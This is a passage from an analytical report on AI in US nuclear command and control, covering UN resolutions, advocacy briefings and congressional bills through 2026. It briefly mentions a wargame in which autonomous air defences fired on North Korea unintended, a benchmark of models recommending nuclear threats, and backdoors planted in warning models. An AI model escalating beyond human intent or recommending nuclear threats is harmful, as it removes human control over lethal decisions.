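- Pakistan, which abstained, argued that the text ignored risks outside nuclear command and differences in how nuclear states run their systems and disclose information about them.
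- Japan told the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that it abstained because the text needed a better balance between risks and opportunities.
- Egypt voted in favour but complained that Mexico had weakened the text to win over the nuclear powers, which rejected it anyway.

RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. American opposition to a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, fits that explanation. Klare reports that the United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 but said this one risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

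Later meetings have not produced a shared pledge of human control. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), so it produced no agreed document that could have included such a pledge. In June, governments and campaigners met in Geneva for an informal exchange of views, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the first UN gathering of its kind on military AI. In December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

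### How AI could steady deterrence

The resolution does too little to address the Western governments' complaint about neglected benefits. Leaders who trust their sensors to detect a real attack and reject a false one have less reason to fire early, which is McGuire's case for using AI in early warning. The case is strongest if both sides have good systems. American officials should want Russia's warning system to be accurate, because the United States would be the target if it failed.

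Shanahan lists other uses that experts consider stabilising, such as monitoring arms control agreements and making warheads safer. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* adds that AI could help people resolve conflicting signals faster and control access to the weapons.

His list also includes more consistent tracking of an adversary's forces, which seems to contradict his warning about constant surveillance. The age of the information explains much of the difference. A weekly count of launchers can reassure a government that its rival isn't preparing to attack, but a location only minutes old can help someone destroy the launcher. Satellites and software built to count launchers could be improved until they could help target them, and a rival might not notice the change.

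The benefit also depends on the rest of a country's nuclear posture. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that a state without silo-based missiles would have less need to launch on warning, so a mistake by the same warning model would do less harm. Shanahan thinks the risks probably outweigh the benefits when AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in launching. His view does not rule out a warning model that gives officers better evidence without hurrying them.

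### Testing the pledges

These pledges are as hard to verify as Saltini's proposed moratorium. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that even inspectors inside a command centre would learn little, because they would need to see the running code, and a determined government could disguise what the code was for. The article concludes that any agreement limiting AI in nuclear command would be fundamentally unverifiable.

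This matters less for the launch decision than it might seem, because leaders have their own reasons to keep that power. The article says no one has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch. That overlooks Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, but the idea does have few supporters, so a promise not to do it is easy to keep without inspectors.

The promise is also modest, since a leader who sees only a machine's recommendation still counts as a human in the loop. The broader Western wording about "informing" decisions might require more, but none of the governments has publicly explained what counts as informing.

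The pledges don't cover the uses that rivals have most reason to fear: tracking submarines and mobile missiles, planting code in another country's launch systems, and using AI to attack satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Governments would find limits on these uses much harder to accept, because they would give up a military advantage without knowing whether their rivals had done the same.

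A pledge that foreigners can't verify can still be useful at home. An officer who objects to a new system can point to the sentence in the Nuclear Posture Review, and a programme manager has to explain how the system complies. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* therefore presents limits that states impose on themselves as more promising, starting with uses where mistakes do little damage and people have time to review the output. In the United States, people with security clearances in the Pentagon and Congress are best placed to check those limits, provided they know what to ask.

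## Why and how advocates set out to inform policymakers

Since about 2018, researchers, campaigners and a few serving officers have tried to tell those people what to ask. They rarely set out their whole argument in one place, but most of it comes down to five premises:

1. A nuclear war would do extreme harm, so even a small change in its probability matters.
2. Few people decide what goes into NC3, and they decide largely in secret.
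3. Those people may not see how learned models fail.
4. The systems they choose now will last for decades.
5. Keeping machine learning out of the riskiest functions costs little.

If all five hold, explaining the risks to a few dozen officials and legislators is a cheap way to reduce a very large danger.

### Testing the premises

Hardly anyone disputes that the harm would be extreme. It is less clear what follows from that. Advocates usually rely on an expected-value calculation:

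expected deaths avoided = reduction in the probability of war × deaths in the war

Suppose a war would kill 100 million people, and a $540,000 project (the size of a real contract described below) makes it less likely by 1 in 10 million. The project prevents ten deaths on average, at $54,000 each, far less than American regulators will spend to prevent one death. But nobody can measure a change that small, or even be sure of its direction. With stakes this high, bad advice could do as much harm as good advice could prevent. If the same project delays software that would have stopped a false alarm, it could make war more likely by the same amount and cause ten deaths on average.

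Decisions about machine learning in nuclear command and control are made in secret, but they involve more than a few people. The Federation of American Scientists' memo on risk assessment names five defence and energy bodies that should write the rules and a sixth that should help apply them. Responsibility for the systems themselves is spread even more widely, so a programme manager could adopt a model without ever meeting anyone who attended a briefing. Secrecy matters mainly because journalists, rival companies and academics can't catch mistakes they never hear about.

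The best evidence that buyers may not see how models fail is the State Department study by Wehsener and colleagues, which found that policymakers knew too little about AI to identify ways of evaluating systems that use it. Yet players in the study's exercise trusted advice from machines less than advice from people, so unfamiliarity doesn't always lead to too much trust. General Cotton, who led STRATCOM, said in 2024 that research had to map the cascading risks and unintended behaviour AI could bring into nuclear decisions. Senior officials seem to know that models can fail, but they lack a way to tell whether a particular model will.

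A short briefing may not be enough for policymakers. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a little AI background changed their answers on an AI's advice more often than people with almost none. Wehsener and colleagues leave open whether officials need more knowledge themselves or just access to someone who has it. Access looks safer, since it does not require officials to become experts.

The satellites, radars and cables used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) stay in service for decades, and Rautenbach dates the last major update of NC3 to the 1980s. But engineers could install a machine learning model ten years into a radar's life and remove it a year later. The layout around the model, including whether officers receive each sensor's data by a separate route, is harder to change, so early advice is most useful when it concerns the layout.

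Keeping machines from ordering a launch has little downside, since almost nobody wants that capability. Keeping AI out of early warning has a bigger one, because a good model might reduce false alarms. Even Rautenbach, who worries a great deal about these systems, thinks a complete ban on AI in NC3 is unrealistic and could leave the United States exposed to rivals who use AI in cyberattacks.

The five premises are good reasons to help officials question vendors, but weaker reasons to tell them which tools to reject.

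### The first warnings, 2018 to 2020

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, issued an early warning in August 2018. Google had just decided to stop helping the US military's drone programme with AI, and EFF thought military planners and defence contractors might struggle to understand why Google's employees had objected. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018), written for those planners and contractors, advised militaries to keep machine learning out of target selection, fire control and most command, control and intelligence roles in the near future. The advice covered the armed forces in general, but it clearly applies to NC3.

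That September, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, held a two-day workshop with the non-profit Technology for Global Security. Gasser, Loss and Reddie (2018) report that policymakers, scholars, engineers and company representatives discussed whether AI should change the American approach to nuclear deterrence. Loss (2018) raised the same question about the period up to the end of the next decade in the workshop's reading list, *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop*. The organisers put the question to officials without lobbying them for a particular answer.

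A workshop on NC3 around the world followed in January 2019, with money from the MacArthur Foundation. Staff at three organisations prepared the Nautilus Institute's *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, which suggests that the people who run these systems in different countries should communicate and cooperate. The organisers planned to publish 29 specialist papers after the report.

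Another warning came from inside the armed forces. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) opens with an imagined morning in May 2024 when American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific. Price worked in the Joint Staff's directorate for strategy, plans and policy, and Wiley commanded a submarine. A school at the National Defense University chose the article for an award. Such authors have an advantage over campaigners because their readers include their colleagues and future bosses.

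Funders' public records describe little work of this kind from those years. The closest match is Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* (2020), which records a $540,000 contract with WestExec, a Washington consultancy. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, paid for the writing and distribution of a report on how the Department of Defense could improve its testing of deep-learning systems. The contract was not specifically about NC3, though a learned model in a warning system would need the same kind of testing.

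The resulting report appears to be *Building Trust through Testing*, which Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz published through WestExec in 2020. Haines became Director of National Intelligence in January 2021. Her appointment suggests why a funder might pay former officials to write such a report, though it doesn't show that the report influenced anyone.

In April 2020, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *When machine learning comes to nuclear communication systems*, which warned that these tools could inadvertently worsen instability in a crisis or speed up an arms race. Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, who helped write the article, later worked on the State Department study.

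### Writing for funders and for the State Department

Some advocates tried to reach officials indirectly, through research funders. Rautenbach (2022) wrote *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* for nuclear grant-makers. He worked on it during a summer fellowship from the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, a group concerned with threats to human survival, and finished it with further grant support.

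Rautenbach judged remedies by how much they would help and how likely governments were to adopt them. Of the remedies he favoured, he thought moving away from launching on warning would help most but had almost no chance of being adopted amid the war in Ukraine and tension over Taiwan. Training operators to be sceptical would help less, but armed forces would probably agree to it because they already want well-trained operators.

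He then suggested that donors fund wargames, unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, and research at institutions that officials already listen to, such as RAND and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In a RAND wargame from 2020, the players for the United States and Japan set their air defences to run without human approval. When North Korea unexpectedly fired a missile over Japan, the system shot it down and then fired on North Korea, which neither player had intended. Rautenbach admits that players in this game were often too aggressive, probably because it was only a game. Funding more such games would probably produce some memorable stories that are weak evidence.

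The field is small enough for an author to know his readers. Rautenbach thanks Matthew Gentzel for discussing the research with him. Gentzel now investigates grants for Longview Philanthropy's nuclear weapons programme, according to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*.

The State Department's arms control bureau sponsored the 2023 study by Wehsener and colleagues. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit in California, carried it out with help from Sandia National Laboratory. The team brought together engineers from the San Francisco Bay Area and policy specialists from Washington. They wanted AI scientists to advise the government as nuclear physicists had during the Cold War.

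Advocates saw considerable obstacles to a full arms control treaty on AI, so they proposed four kinds of smaller steps. Governments could renounce or limit AI in certain military systems, agree on standards for its responsible use, train officials and diplomats, and improve hotlines and other crisis links. Officials could begin the training immediately, without a rival's agreement.

The Institute for Security and Technology has continued this work. Its *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* describes four working groups, on competition, foreign views, technical trends and governance. The groups plan to produce material for the Department of Defense, STRATCOM, the National Security Council, other nuclear-armed governments and companies that build AI.

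### A film, a brief and a roundtable

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of technology, tried to reach the public as well as officials. In July 2023 it released a short film, "Artificial Escalation". The title refers to a feedback loop in which rival countries' AI systems respond to each other's moves with stronger and stronger ones until people lose control of the conflict. People who would never read a technical report can learn about such a loop from a film, but a dramatisation is not evidence that it would happen.

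That November, Hamza Chaudhry and Landon Klein wrote the institute's brief for American policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (a separate work from the 2025 journal article of the same name). They made six groups of recommendations:

- Prohibit or tightly limit AI in the riskiest military decisions, and set criteria for meaningful human control of NC3.
- Require meaningful human control by law for any potentially lethal use of force, nuclear or conventional.
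- Renounce the first use of nuclear weapons, and expand hotlines with adversaries.
- Lead other countries in setting standards.
- Audit and stress-test military AI before buying it.
- Fund research on managing AI risks in NC3.

Advocates also wanted the government to license advanced civilian AI. Several of these requests are hard to reconcile with the premise that restraint requires little sacrifice. Renouncing first use of nuclear weapons would overturn a long-standing American policy, and a legislator who opposed that might dismiss the whole brief, including its sensible request for testing before purchase.

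Chaudhry and Klein are also too confident about automation bias. They claim that people would be unlikely to reject an AI's report of an enemy launch, true or false, and support the general point with a BBC feature about trust in machines. Players in the State Department exercise, whose results came out nine months earlier, had shown the opposite tendency. Officials who know about the exercise might reasonably wonder what else the brief has simplified.

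The institute then funded a day of unclassified talks, which the Federation of American Scientists hosted in Washington on 27 February 2025. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the federation in 1945. The 30 participants came from the executive branch, Congress, universities, think tanks and philanthropy. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises their views for policymakers.

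Participants broadly agreed that using AI for maintenance was low-risk and using it for decision support was high-risk. They noted that AI meant to give leaders more time could do the opposite, because quick analysis encourages quick decisions. They disagreed about who would resist the technology. Some expected national leaders, who tend to be older, to distrust it, while others said leaders often accept AI more readily than their staff do.

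Participants with government experience thought adoption would be slow because much of the existing equipment is too old to run AI. The federation presents this delay as a chance to set rules before AI is adopted. It recommends writing guidelines and metrics for proposed uses, turning human control into specific technical and training requirements, comparing AI with simpler alternatives, opening talks with other nuclear powers, and keeping human skills strong.

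Legislators who relied on the federation's publications could still come away confused about the stakes of using AI for early warning. Its roundtable report lists early warning among the low-stakes uses, while its memo ranks it near the top. This is probably because the roundtable participants first had older, rule-based software in mind and became more worried when they considered generative AI.

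The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that modernising NC3 requires better governance as well as better equipment. In March, the federation also reported on a further meeting, for which the nuclear specialists Ankit Panda and Austin Long wrote background papers (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The experts there saw significant room for policy to reduce the risks, and some areas where AI could help.

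Both the Future of Life Institute's brief and the federation's roundtable report ask the government to write meaningful human control into its rules. The federation says its report does not necessarily reflect its funders' views, and there is no reason to doubt that. But given the funding, a congressional aide who hears the same advice from both groups should not count it as two independent opinions.

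### Comparing the requests

Other groups have asked for legislation. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wants the United States to codify its commitment that only humans can launch nuclear weapons. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Guerra (2024) calls for codified oversight of AI in nuclear command and is particularly concerned about mistrust between the United States and China.

| Request | Who makes it | What it would change | Main weakness |
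|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on automated launch | Public Citizen | Turns an existing promise into law | Leaves warnings and advice untouched |
| Moratorium, or keeping models out of critical roles for now | Saltini; Eckersley | Stops some purchases | Someone must decide when it ends |
| Risk assessment | Federation of American Scientists memo | Officials review each use before approving it | STRATCOM would help judge its own tools |
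| Testing before purchase | Chaudhry and Klein | Vendors must supply evidence | Tests can't reproduce a nuclear war |
| Comparison with alternatives | Federation of American Scientists roundtable report | Officials must show that AI beats a simpler fix | Easy to do as a formality |
| Talks with rivals | Wehsener and colleagues | Each side learns what the other fears | Neither can check what it hears |

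A ban on automated launch is the easiest policy to explain and would change the least. Comparing AI with its alternatives deserves more attention than it gets. If the aim is to give the President more time, a change in doctrine or a better communications link might do so with less risk than a learned model. The federation notes that nobody has tested the claims for AI against such options, and that much of this work needs no classified information. Officials could make the comparison without first deciding whether AI is good or bad.

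Rautenbach cites SUBSAFE, the US Navy's safety programme for submarines, as evidence that strict standards can work. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost a submarine outside combat about once every three years. Since the programme began in 1963, it has not lost any submarine that SUBSAFE had certified. However, SUBSAFE inspectors check things like welds and pipes, which fail in ways engineers understand. Inspectors of a learned model would know much less about how it fails. NC3 could still copy SUBSAFE's continuous checking throughout a system's life.

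### Objections and replies

Officials already accept human control, so a campaign to persuade them about launch orders alone would be mostly pointless. But participants in the 2025 roundtable found no agreement on what the existing pledges mean in practice. The journal article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that a phrase such as "meaningful human control" directs more attention to what the person should do.

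There are also signs that human approval can become a formality. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* recounts claims that Israeli personnel, under pressure to find more targets, sometimes acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI system called Lavender. It mentions similar worries about Project Maven, the Pentagon's target-identification programme. These are press claims about conventional war, and nuclear staff work under different rules, but they describe what can happen when people must review many machine recommendations in little time.

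At least one senior officer has also questioned the human role. Rautenbach quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then the commander of NORAD, as saying that the military had to "get away from" having a human in the loop. O'Shaughnessy does not mention nuclear weapons in the quotation, but the attack assessment depends on the NORAD commander's judgement.

At SIPRI workshops in 2020, participants doubted that any government would launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike just because an algorithm predicted an attack. They expected leaders to wait for sensors to confirm it. Rautenbach is less sure, because waiting would remove the main reason for having a system that predicts attacks. His argument applies best to leaders who had bought such a system in order to act early.

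A harder objection is that outsiders can't see classified systems and may be warning about things nobody plans to do. The federation's roundtable report, for example, opens by saying that no government guidance exists on AI in NC3, but later says that there is no *known* agreed guidance. Because the meeting was unclassified, its thirty participants could establish only the second claim.

Outsiders can study how people and models fail without knowing where the Pentagon will use the models. Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, did this with experiments on automation bias in both people and language models. Ideally, outsiders would supply tests and questions, and people with clearances would apply them. Advocates weaken their case when they claim to know what is inside the classified systems.

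Some critics say that advocates talk too much about launch and overlook decision support. That is fair of the slogans but less so of the longer documents. Chaudhry and Klein write that human involvement only at the end of the process is unlikely to be enough, and participants in the 2025 roundtable spent most of their time discussing AI that supports decisions. The memo makes the same point about Congress's 2024 statement on human control, noting that AI raises problems beyond who makes the final decision. But "no robot launches" is a simpler request than "keep a separate line to the radar crew", and officials may adopt it and consider the matter closed.

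Warnings could also delay useful tools. If a classifier would have prevented a false alarm during a crisis, delaying it by two years could be dangerous, and the people who caused the delay would probably never find out. Advocates can reduce this risk by naming the uses they support. A general warning about "AI in nuclear weapons" gives a cautious official no basis for approving maintenance software while questioning advisory software. The roundtable explicitly supported maintenance uses, and its participants blamed slow adoption on old equipment and missing budgets, not outside criticism.

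AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* challenges the research and advocacy on AI and nuclear war. It describes scores of research projects backed by millions of dollars, and its title suggests that the real danger lies with people. Researchers who depend on these grants have a reason to keep finding danger, but the funders it lists include the Department of Defense and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which have little to gain from exaggerating the flaws of their own tools. Software would still be a concern if people were the real danger, because the worry is mostly about what software leads people to believe. Some remedies, such as giving the President more time to decide, would help whether the danger comes from people or software.

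### Whether the briefings changed anything

There is no clear public evidence that any of these reports, films or meetings changed a decision about a nuclear system. The organisations can show only that they had access to officials. The State Department sponsored one study, and staff from the executive branch and Congress attended the 2025 roundtable.

The best-documented change in policy, the 2022 pledge of human control, came from within the government. Earlier workshops may have influenced the people involved, but in his account to ChinaTalk, McGuire gives more weight to his own proposal and to the fact that his colleagues were busy arguing about other things. If that is typical, advocates should put less into reaching large audiences and more into helping the few officials who already care.

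Sixteen months after the federation's roundtable identified a lack of guidance, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. Its public text leaves out nuclear weapons, which is a discouraging sign. Still, a briefing could have led a programme manager to drop a bad idea or add a test without the public ever learning of it. Influence on Congress is easier to look for because bills are public.

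## What Congress was asked to do, and what it did

Legislators have proposed several bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but by early December 2026 none was known to have become law. Congress has instead passed a short statement of opinion and policy in the defence act for fiscal 2025.

If a ban passes, it will probably be as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy. The NDAA is one of the few bills Congress passes every year, so legislators try to attach their proposals to it. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has passed as part of the NDAA. An older nuclear example is the Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War and began as a proposed amendment to the NDAA (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

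### The 2023 bill

In April 2023, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons. All four were Democrats except Buck, a Republican. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders co-sponsored the bill. In a press release reprinted by Framingham Source, a local news site, the sponsors said they wanted to guard against "any future change in policy", but did not claim that the Pentagon planned to automate launches.

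The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) is five pages long, and most of it is findings. Its binding part would prohibit using federal money, in any fiscal year, to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for launching one, with an autonomous weapons system that lacks meaningful human control.

Two definitions determine how far this reaches. The sponsors took "autonomous weapons system" from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy, where it means a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets on its own. They defined "meaningful human control" as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the time, location and manner of use. This definition is more precise than most, but it does not cover whether the person understands the situation or has time to think.

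The bill would probably have outlawed the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin later proposed, because a machine would choose when to launch. Like the directive, it would not have covered warning classifiers or advisory language models, which are not weapons systems. For the same reason, its clause on selecting targets would have allowed a planning tool to propose every target in a strike if a person approved the list.

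The sponsors knew of the wider problem, since their findings quote the 2022 pledge on "informing and executing" the President's decisions, but the ban they wrote covers executing and not informing. They may have thought a narrow ban was easier to pass, or easier to enforce, since officials can more easily tell whether a machine launched a missile than whether it informed a decision.

The bill did not pass, although some websites wrongly say it did. AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as defunct, but also carries the stock phrase "proposed and/or enacted", which is easy to misread. Fox News reported that Markey also turned the bill into an amendment to the annual defence bill. He offered it alongside other amendments that, according to his office, would advance disarmament and move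 money from nuclear weapons development to vaccine research. Those other amendments might have made senators who wanted both human control and new missiles wary of supporting it.

### Section 1638, clause by clause

In December 2024 Congress enacted a much milder provision. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the text, which has two clauses expressing the "sense of Congress" and one stating a policy.

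In the opening clause, Congress endorses the "considered use" of AI and machine learning, finding that it offers opportunities to make strategic communications and early warning networks more secure, to plan more efficiently so as to reduce collateral damage, and to model how weapons work as they age. Congress did not define "considered", which presumably means careful.

On early warning, Congress endorsed tools that strengthen the *security* of the warning networks, which most naturally means defending them against intruders. It did not address using a model to judge whether a track is a missile. Its endorsement of tools for planning is fairly broad, and STRATCOM could cite it to support a tool that drafts or ranks options.

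The next clause requires "particular care", even in these uses, to ensure that AI does not increase the risk that someone could compromise the country's most critical strategic assets. The idea of compromise fits data poisoning and tampering, such as an adversary planting a backdoor in a warning model, better than it fits unintended errors, such as a model mistaking sunlight for a missile.

Then comes the policy. The use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and Congress names three ways in which it might:

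- through the functionality of weapons systems;
- through the validation of communications from command authorities, which would include the codes that crews check before a launch;
- through the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

People cite the last item as a guarantee of human control, but Congress asked for positive human actions only in the *execution* of the President's decisions. A positive human action is a deliberate act, such as turning a key, rather than a failure to stop a machine. Like Markey's bill, the section leaves out "informing". It also presupposes a decision by the President without requiring him to make it during the attack. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode might therefore comply, as long as crews still turned their keys.

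AGORA's summary overstates the section. It says the section "requires" positive human actions for the President's decisions to remain intact, but the statute uses the word "should".

The provision is a statement of policy, which carries somewhat more weight than a sense of Congress. A sense of Congress is an opinion. It creates no duty or penalty, and nobody can sue to enforce it. A statement of policy records the government's policy in statute, and a court or a Pentagon lawyer might use it to interpret another provision whose meaning is unclear. But Congress attached no order, deadline, reporting requirement or spending limit to this one, so an official who ignored it would have broken no enforceable rule.

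Congress writes binding rules for nuclear forces when it wants to. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, it has prohibited the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles every year since fiscal 2017. The fiscal 2026 act made that prohibition permanent and also barred the Air Force from keeping fewer than 450 launch facilities. A minimum number of missiles is easier to specify than a requirement for human judgement, which may partly explain why Congress has treated the two differently, but a rule that no machine may order a launch would not have been hard to draft.

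Section 1638 still has some value. Unlike the 2022 pledge, it stays in force until Congress repeals it. It also gives congressional staff a reason to ask at any budget hearing how a new system protects the three safeguards.

### Encode's claim to Section 1638

Encode, a group that campaigns on AI policy, says it helped write the section. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode says it worked with offices of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees and led a coalition of former defence officials, former National Security Council staff, AI safety researchers, arms control experts and civil society groups. Encode names Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs as the measure's champions in Congress.

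Some of Encode's description of the section does not match the text. Encode calls it the first American policy on AI in nuclear command, but the Biden administration had published its pledge of human control two years earlier. Sunny Gandhi, an Encode vice president, made the narrower claim that there had previously been "zero laws" on the subject, which may well be right. Encode also says the section ensures that final authorisation stays under human control, but the provision is not binding, so it cannot ensure this. Encode says the policy allows AI in early warning, but nothing had forbidden that before, and Congress mentioned only the security of the networks.

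Credit for the section is harder to establish. Only Encode has published a detailed account of how it came about, and none of the committees, the three legislators or the other coalition members appears to have publicly confirmed that account. Encode doesn't name the coalition's members or identify the words it contributed. In its announcement, Encode also claims a key role in developing SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, but doesn't mention that the governor had vetoed it.

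The account could still be true, since committee staff often take draft language from outside groups and have little reason to advertise it. But judging by the text, other people seem to have had at least as much influence. Markey and Lieu wanted a funding ban and meaningful human control, and the section contains neither. It opens with the benefits of AI, which sounds more like the Pentagon's position than a campaigner's. Encode may have asked for a ban and got this weaker language, or it may have offered mild language from the start because it could pass.

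Encode most likely took part and had some effect. It is unknown whether Congress would have passed something similar anyway, because other organisations were also asking for a law on human control. A dated early draft of the section with the coalition's comments would settle much of this, and a letter from a committee aide would also help.

The symbolic law does not seem to have used up legislators' interest in the subject, which campaigners could also worry about. Within eighteen months, a Senate committee had taken up a version that would bind the Pentagon.

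### The fiscal 2026 act

President Trump signed the next defence act on 18 December 2025. It contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to Basumallik and colleagues, but apparently none on AI in nuclear command. Their survey mentions none, and neither does the Federation of American Scientists' review of the act's nuclear provisions or the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). All three are selective, and the act is 1,259 pages long, so they could have left out a minor clause, but they are unlikely to have left out a ban on launch by AI.

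Several general provisions could still apply to nuclear software. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all AI and machine-learning systems the department uses, covering threats such as data poisoning and unauthorised access. Section 1532 bars the department from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but allows case-by-case waivers. The section names DeepSeek, one of the two models most likely to recommend nuclear threats in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues.

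Section 1533 looks the most useful, because it orders a team of officials to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. But the framework is not due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Congress defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, and excluded systems still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful tools may have very few users. A widely used tool for writing office emails would need an assessment, but a model that helps a few dozen officers at NORAD and STRATCOM judge an attack could fall below the threshold, even if it informs a launch decision.

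Section 1535 requires the department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and its report must include a strategy for guardrails that maintain "appropriate human decision-making". Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and by the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that the department had set it up.

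Congress has also required more reporting on Directive 3000.09. Under the fiscal 2024 act, the department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Under the fiscal 2025 act, it must report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days whenever the department waives the directive's reviews. So if the department has finished the update that Trump ordered in June 2026 without announcing it, the committees should still hear about it. However, these requirements share the directive's main limit, which is that they don't cover warning models because those models aren't weapons.

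### The bills of 2026

Democrats then made five proposals in the spring and early summer of 2026, during the war with Iran and the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes three of them.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, from March, would prohibit the department from using AI to authorise a nuclear launch. It would also require human authorisation before an autonomous system carries out a lethal strike.

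Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act on 2 June. It would restrict the use of AI in deploying nuclear weapons and require senior officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI. It would also ban using AI to target nuclear weapons, a provision that none of the other four is known to include.

Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, introduced on 8 June, would write into law a ban on removing humans from decisions involving the use of nuclear weapons. "Decisions involving" could cover more than the final order, perhaps including the judgement that an attack is under way. But the ban would not stop a human from accepting whatever the screen shows. The bill's protections for personnel who report safety concerns about AI, which include confidential and anonymous channels, may be more useful in practice. They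 would help an engineer who knows that a warning model failed a test more than a duty officer who has three minutes to decide whether to believe the model. The bill would also require a new review whenever developers significantly modify the AI in a weapon.

Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam proposed writing Directive 3000.09 into law (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* describes Kelly's measure as applying to autonomous weapons in general and mentions no nuclear clause. Trump had ordered a rewrite of the directive, and Kelly's measure would stop the Pentagon from loosening the requirements that way.

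The fifth proposal came from Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Senator Chris Coons, who holds the equivalent position on defence spending. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) opens by making it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It then forbids the Secretary of Defense from using either "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon", unless another statute allows it. No known statute does, so the exception has little effect today.

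The Coons–Reed bill is the most interesting of the five for early warning because it would regulate "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons. Officials would have to review each one before development and again before use. They would check that there were plans to test it under realistic conditions, including an adversary's actions, and that someone was monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could make the system fail. The monitoring requirement addresses distribution shift. Approval would lapse after three years.

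It is unclear whether a nuclear warning model would get this review. The bill assigns an AI capability to the higher of two risk levels if its failure would "severely affect" the department's ability to carry out the mission it serves, and a warning model plainly qualifies. But the bill exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a warning model is not a weapon system. A programme manager could cite this exemption to avoid the review. The bill also treats a "substantially similar variant" of an approved system as approved. This is sensible for a missile, but two versions of a learned model can look almost identical and behave differently. The bill separately calls for testing later changes, which would reduce the problem for the systems it covers.

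### What the Senate committee chose

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for military AI into its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and takes substantial portions from Kelly and Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, however, describe the measure as Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted it into the base text even though all the 2026 bills had come from Democrats. Kelly then voted against the whole defence bill over its cost and the war in Iran, but the committee approved it by 18 votes to 9.

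The draft would prohibit using AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck had sought much the same thing in 2023. This version would bind the department directly rather than limit spending.

The scope of the ban depends on how the word "for" is read. The department's lawyers would probably read the clause as forbidding AI to *make* the decision. But in ordinary English, using a model to rank the President's strike options is also using it for that decision. On this reading the ban would cover much of the decision support that STRATCOM's commanders want. The committee almost certainly didn't intend that, since its draft also urges the department to maximise its use of AI. Legislators could remove the doubt by writing "make", or by saying which kinds of advice to restrict.

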